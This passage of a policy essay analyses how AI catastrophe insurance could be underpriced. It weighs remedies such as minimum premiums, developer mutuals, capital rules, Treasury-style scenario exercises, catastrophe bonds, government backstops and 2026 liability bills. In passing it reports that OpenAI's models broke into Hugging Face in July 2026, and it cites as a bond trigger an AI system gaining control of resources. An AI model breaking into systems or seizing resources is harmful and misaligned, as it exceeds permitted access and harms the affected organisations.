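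His objections about competition are stronger. Massachusetts set car insurance rates for all companies until it loosened the system in 2007. Nine new insurers then entered, and prices fell by 8.2% on average. An AI floor could also protect established insurers, by stopping newcomers with better tests or cheaper capital from charging less. It could also remove a developer's reward for being careful. If the floor assumed a 1% risk for every developer, one whose true risk was 0.3% would pay more than three times the right price. Sinha and Jyoti note that in India, firms that had never made a claim paid more because GIC Re's rule applied to their whole industry. A floor that varied with safety test results would avoid some of this, if the tests could show how likely a disaster was.

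The most immediate harm would be to the supply of cover. Insurers offer little AI catastrophe cover now, and a minimum premium wouldn't make them offer more unless it persuaded cautious insurers that rivals couldn't undercut them later. If the minimum were too high, developers would buy less cover. If regulators didn't update it for years, as happened with India's tariffs, it would stop matching the risk as the models changed. A law could limit that problem by making the minimum expire every year unless the regulator renewed it.

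No government or scholar seems to have made a well-known proposal for a legal minimum premium on AI insurance, though a less prominent one may exist. Trout recommends compulsory cover and pooled capacity, which would reduce price competition without setting a minimum premium. A minimum premium makes more sense as an addition to compulsory cover than as a law on its own, and would be much less necessary if a single pool sold the insurance.

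## Remedies other than a minimum premium

A legal minimum premium would stop the most optimistic insurer from setting the price, but it wouldn't raise capital, uncover risks that insurers had overlooked, or charge anyone for harm above the policy limit. Other proposals address those problems, and several begin with a law requiring developers to buy insurance.

### Compulsory cover for a few developers

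Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory. One, a broad and shallow law, would make many companies, including businesses that only use AI, carry around $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. They could buy it from any insurer, including their own captives. He expects several specialist insurers to compete. Uncertainty would push their prices up, but they would also want market share and claims data, which would push prices down. If the law accepted financially weak insurers, competition from them could lower prices further. He doubts the effect would be large, because weak insurers trying to repair their ratings might avoid such a new market. The biggest developers would use captives, and other companies' policies would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it.

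Trout prefers a narrow and deep law. It would apply only to the few companies building the most advanced models, and only to named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer that is not a captive and that AM Best rates A or higher.

Naming the catastrophes would force insurers to think about them, and the rating requirement would keep out insurers with little to lose. The high limit would make the premium reflect more of the harm, although $2 billion is only 2% of the $100 billion disaster in the earlier example. None of this would prevent a winner's curse if ten strong insurers competed to sell the coverage, but Trout expects only one to offer it.

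Insurers told Trout they would supply little cover above $500 million, and he expects the shortage to push developers into setting up an insurer of their own. If the law took effect before that insurer existed, developers would have to stop work or regulators would have to waive the rule. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory. Congress avoided this problem with nuclear power by requiring only as much cover as private insurers would sell.

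### One insurer instead of several

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, would first choose a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. He adds that federal law already shields insurers from much antitrust law, but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily turn a developer away. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators approve for risks the ordinary market won't cover. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual would, and he wants the government to threaten to create such a pool.

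Either arrangement would deal with insurers' differing risk estimates, because no rival could undercut the single insurer. That insurer could also afford more safety research. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival, which can charge them less because they are now safer.

The obvious weakness of a mutual is that its owners would set their own premiums, and Trout suspects them of underestimating the danger. He replies that no single member would control the board, and that members would watch one another because they would share the losses. If five equal members split a $2 billion loss, each would pay $400 million, so four of them would have good reason to object if the fifth were careless. But all five would save money by agreeing on a low premium, and only a disaster would show that it was too low.

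Five members is also a small group to share the cost of a catastrophe, compared with the 95 reactors in the American nuclear scheme. It would be better for members to pay in advance because a disaster could leave them all short of cash, as it could nuclear operators. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to draw on reinsurers' expertise but don't expect reinsurers to supply most of the money.

A joint underwriting association seems better than a mutual at preventing underpricing, because the association's money would come from insurers that don't benefit from low AI premiums. A mutual would probably know more about the technology, and Trout gives more weight to its ability to make developers safer. A mutual's premiums would be more trustworthy if outsiders, such as reinsurers with a substantial share of the risk, helped set them.

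A single liability insurer might not want safety standards to rise. Where victims must prove negligence, courts usually compare a company with the rest of its industry, so higher standards could make more of the insurer's customers liable. Trout would therefore combine a single insurer with strict liability. Others worry that a large insurer would lobby against any expansion of liability, but he cites a study of American tort reforms that found surprisingly little evidence of such influence.

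### Capital rules

An insurer that puts the yearly chance of the $1 billion AI disaster at 0.3% may not have to hold capital for it under the usual once-in-200-years requirement. A supervisor could instead require capital for a named scenario, however unlikely the insurer thinks it is.

This rule would achieve much of what a price floor would. In the earlier example, the optimistic insurer might charge $8 million a year for the layer. If it had to hold capital against the whole $1 billion, at a cost of 5% of the limit, it would need to charge $53 million, which is close to the correct price of $60 million. The supervisor wouldn't have to know the probability of the disaster or set a price. The rule would also address the weak solvency incentive, because it would stop a company with $100 million of its own money from promising to pay $1 billion.

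The main objection to this remedy is that it would penalise large insurers with many unrelated risks, which can safely use the same capital for hurricanes and for AI. These are the insurers a regulator would want selling this cover. However, an insurer's AI losses may coincide with its other losses. Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies produced about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns between ChatGPT's release and about 2025, and that even an insurer with no AI policies would suffer investment losses if confidence in the AI industry collapsed. A supervisor could therefore reasonably give insurers less credit for diversification on AI risk than on earthquake risk.

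Reinsurance is a harder problem because an insurer that passes the risk on usually needs less capital, as the Californian companies did when life insurers offered them cheap reinsurance. The rule would work only if the reinsurer had to hold capital for the same scenario, but many reinsurers are supervised in other countries.

Trout's rating requirement has a similar aim, but ratings gave little warning of three large American insurer failures in the 1980s. The requirement also does little to change the incentives of the people who set prices. Trout mentions a suggestion that underwriters may underprice risks whose claims take years to arrive, because their successors will face the losses. Insurers could hold back part of underwriters' pay for several years, although they would have to hold it back much longer for it to reflect a once-in-a-century disaster.

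### Finding the exposure nobody priced

Supervisors need to know what AI risks insurers have taken on before they can require capital for them. Trout and colleagues want American and British authorities to collect basic figures on AI cover, possibly including the number of policies, the premiums and the loss ratios. For catastrophes, a more useful figure would be how much insurers could owe if one model failed. The insurer in the earlier example had 1,000 customers, 300 of whom depended on the same model. With limits of $25 million each, it could owe as much as $7.5 billion after one fault, and neither its premiums nor its loss ratio would reveal this.

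They also want supervisors to set a date by which insurers must end silent coverage. Lloyd's did this for cyber risk in July 2019, when it told its syndicates to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting with some kinds of insurance in January 2020. CSIS proposes a similar deadline for AI, by which insurers would declare for each kind of policy whether it covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. As an example of what can happen without a deadline, CSIS cites a Delaware ruling in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend the company against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

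A deadline for insurers to write down their position on AI risk would lead to more exclusions, as CSIS admits. CSIS argues that buyers who know about a gap will ask for cover, and that insurers can then price it. The cyber market developed this way, but its buyers wanted modest amounts of cover for frequent losses. For AI catastrophes, a deadline might just remove the cover. It is still a good remedy where insurers charge nothing by oversight, since they can't overlook a risk if they have to write down their position on it. But it doesn't help where insurers charge too little because their estimates of the risk vary widely.

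### Compulsory scenario exercises

Since 2016 the US Treasury has used a yearly exercise to make insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for AI. In the Treasury's 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gave insurers the crash coordinates and told them how long to assume the cloud outage would last. Each insurer calculated its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much the government would pay under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

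Insurers with at least $10 million of relevant premiums have had to take part since 2017. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a voluntary exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. They estimate that the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones. American insurers made this mistake about terrorism before 2001. Carpenter and colleagues propose having some people invent and refine catastrophe scenarios and others, with underwriting skills, estimate the losses. They argue that this would be worthwhile even if the estimates were noisy, because thinking through a disaster also suggests ways to prevent it.

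They consider the objection that AI disasters could be far larger and less predictable than a terrorist attack. They reply that many AI disasters would do familiar kinds of damage, so an estimate for an engineered virus or a power cut is useful whatever the cause. They also address the worry that such exercises would spread panic, arguing that underwriters would play down the least plausible scenarios.

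But insurers in the exercise estimate how much a disaster would cost, and the price of the $1 billion layer depends mostly on how often it would happen. Ten insurers could agree that the Virginia attack would cost them $5 billion and still disagree tenfold about its probability. The Treasury could add a question about probability and publish the range of answers. An insurer whose estimate was a fifth of the median would then be warned of the winner's curse before it sold any cover. The Treasury receives the terrorism results combined and anonymized, so a supervisor would need the individual answers to question that insurer.

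Exclusions could also make the results misleading. If insurers excluded AI losses from their policies, they could truthfully report tiny losses from a disaster that cost everyone else $100 billion. An AI version of the exercise should therefore include the total harm as well as the insured part.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds. Investors would put their money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay the investors a yearly fee, much like an insurance premium. If a disaster specified in the bond happened, some or all of the collateral would be used to pay for the damage. Otherwise, investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

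The contract must define the event that triggers payment. A court award would match the developer's liability, but investors and victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but a developer might owe billions after a disaster that didn't trigger payment. The proposal's other option is a threshold for AI losses across the whole industry. That avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

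The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and adds four to six times that amount for uncertainty:

yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the collateral

Investors would therefore receive five to seven times the expected loss, compared with a long-run average of 2.69 times for catastrophe bonds. For $1 billion of cover, the developer would pay $100 million to $140 million a year. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers might each be willing to pay about $10 million, which would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral in total. It hopes the collateral will grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Trout and colleagues report that bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Bonds are expensive because their collateral can back only one promise, while an insurer can use the same capital to back many.

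Full collateral solves the problem of insurers' weak incentive to stay solvent, because the money for claims is set aside from the first day and investors can't leave a loss to a guarantee fund.

Whether bonds also avoid the winner's curse depends on how many investors are needed to buy an issue. Suppose that investment funds of equal size disagree as widely as the insurers in the earlier example, with a median estimate of 1%. If the developer needs money from half of them, it must pay enough to attract a fund that puts the chance at about 1%. If a tenth of the funds can buy the whole issue, it only has to attract a fund that puts the chance at about 0.28%. The first AI bonds would be small enough for a few optimists to buy them all, but the problem would shrink as the bonds grew.

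Investors may also all make the same error, because buyers of catastrophe bonds usually rely on a single modelling firm's analysis, which the seller of the bond commissions. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would reveal much about the risk, because developers know much more than investors and somebody still has to do the costly work of measuring the risk before the sale.

One advantage of bonds over policies is that investors can trade them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the price of a traded AI bond would probably have moved within days, whereas premiums might not have changed until the next renewal. But bond prices would be a noisy measure of the risk. AI Frontiers notes that a disaster would also hurt AI companies' shares, so investors would want a higher yield to compensate for losing money on both at once. A high yield could reflect that as much as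 a high probability of disaster.

AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be evidence that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors stayed away because they didn't understand the trigger, as reinsurers tend to do when they suspect they are missing something important.

### Government backstops

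Governments may have to pay for the largest disasters whether or not they plan to, since they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help. Trout and colleagues propose a structure like the one for nuclear insurance, in which private insurers pay first, then the AI industry as a whole, then the government. In return, the government could demand security measures or fees. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of the models, which no private tester could produce. Government involvement would then address insurers' lack of information as well as the shortage of capital.

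A free backstop would make underpricing worse. Suppose the government pays 80% of any loss above $200 million on the $1 billion layer. After a disaster the insurer would owe $360 million and the government $640 million. With a true chance of 1% a year and a capital charge of 5% of what the insurer could owe, the yearly price would change as follows:

| | No backstop | Free backstop | Backstop with a fee equal to the government's expected loss |
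|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's expected loss | $10 million | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Insurer's cost of capital | $50 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Government's fee | none | none | $6.4 million |
| Developer pays | $60 million | $21.6 million | $28 million |

The free backstop cuts the price by $38.4 million. With the same kind of capital charge, an insurer that mistakenly put the chance at 0.3% would cut it by only $7 million. Competition would make insurers pass the subsidy on to the developer, which would then pay about a third of the proper price for the danger it creates. Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

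Even with the fee, the developer pays less than half of the original price, because the government doesn't charge for capital. Some of the reduction is a real saving, because a government can borrow after a disaster and needn't keep money ready, though taxpayers still bear the risk.

CSIS would have Congress prepare a backstop but phase it in only once there is data on AI incidents. It argues that if private insurance works, as the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. The government would indeed spend nothing in that case, but insurers would price every policy knowing that the backstop was there, so it could encourage risk-taking for decades without paying a claim. The government's earnings from its nuclear scheme, which Trout and colleagues cite in the scheme's favour, are also weak evidence that the fees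 were high enough, since no accident has reached the government's layer.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for harm that private insurers can't cover. Developers would have to buy this coverage, at fees that reflected their risk. The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including people at the developers, and scoring their answers with a method called Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted score highest, so experts do best by answering honestly if the method's assumptions hold.

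This method suits catastrophes because the government can score experts' estimates without waiting for a disaster. The fee would draw on many estimates instead of the lowest one, which avoids the winner's curse, and it could include harm above any private limit. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm above a $1 billion private limit is $990 million a year. But experts who all made the same mistake would still score well. Developers would also have a strong reason to lobby against a fee of that size, and there would be no claims to show whether it was accurate.

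### Bills on AI liability and oversight

The main American bills of 2026 deal more with audits and liability than with insurance. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, it would require developers with more than $500 million of revenue to hire a licensed private verifier to check them every six months. It would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. In July, the two introduced part of the draft in the House as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

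Illinois passed a law in July that requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and both Illinois and New York now require outside audits. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial starting in July 2027, under a law it passed in June. Under an Ohio bill, still in committee in early August, courts would presume that a company wasn't liable for harms its verifier had checked for, unless there was strong evidence of serious misconduct.

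Audits could narrow the disagreement between insurers by giving them all better information. But the legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that Connecticut and Ohio would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules guard against corruption, but if honest verifiers disagreed about a model, its developer could still hire the one that saw the least risk, which is another case of the winner's curse. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the verifiers itself.

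Proposed bills differ on whether AI developers should be liable for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. Victims wouldn't need to prove a defect, and each developer involved could owe the full amount, according to the institute's summary (2026). An Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from lawsuits when somebody uses their models to cause a catastrophe. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) gives the threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The bill reached a Senate committee on AI in February.

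Such a shield would make catastrophe insurance very cheap without any insurer making a mistake. If victims can't sue, the insurer's expected loss is close to zero, and so is the correct premium, while the danger stays the same. Strict liability would raise both the expected loss and the correct premium. If victims of the 1% disaster would win in court only half the time under current law, the expected loss on the $1 billion layer is $5 million a year, and strict liability would double it.

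A change like that could also make existing policies too cheap, as it did with asbestos. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026), in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, advise underwriters to follow these bills for that reason. Legislators could give insurers time to change their prices by applying new liability only to harm that happens after a set date.

CSIS found that European legislation on AI liability had stalled or been withdrawn. The think tank Bruegel has proposed reviving the abandoned rules and adding a public register of AI incidents, but CSIS saw no sign in September 2026 that the idea was gaining support.
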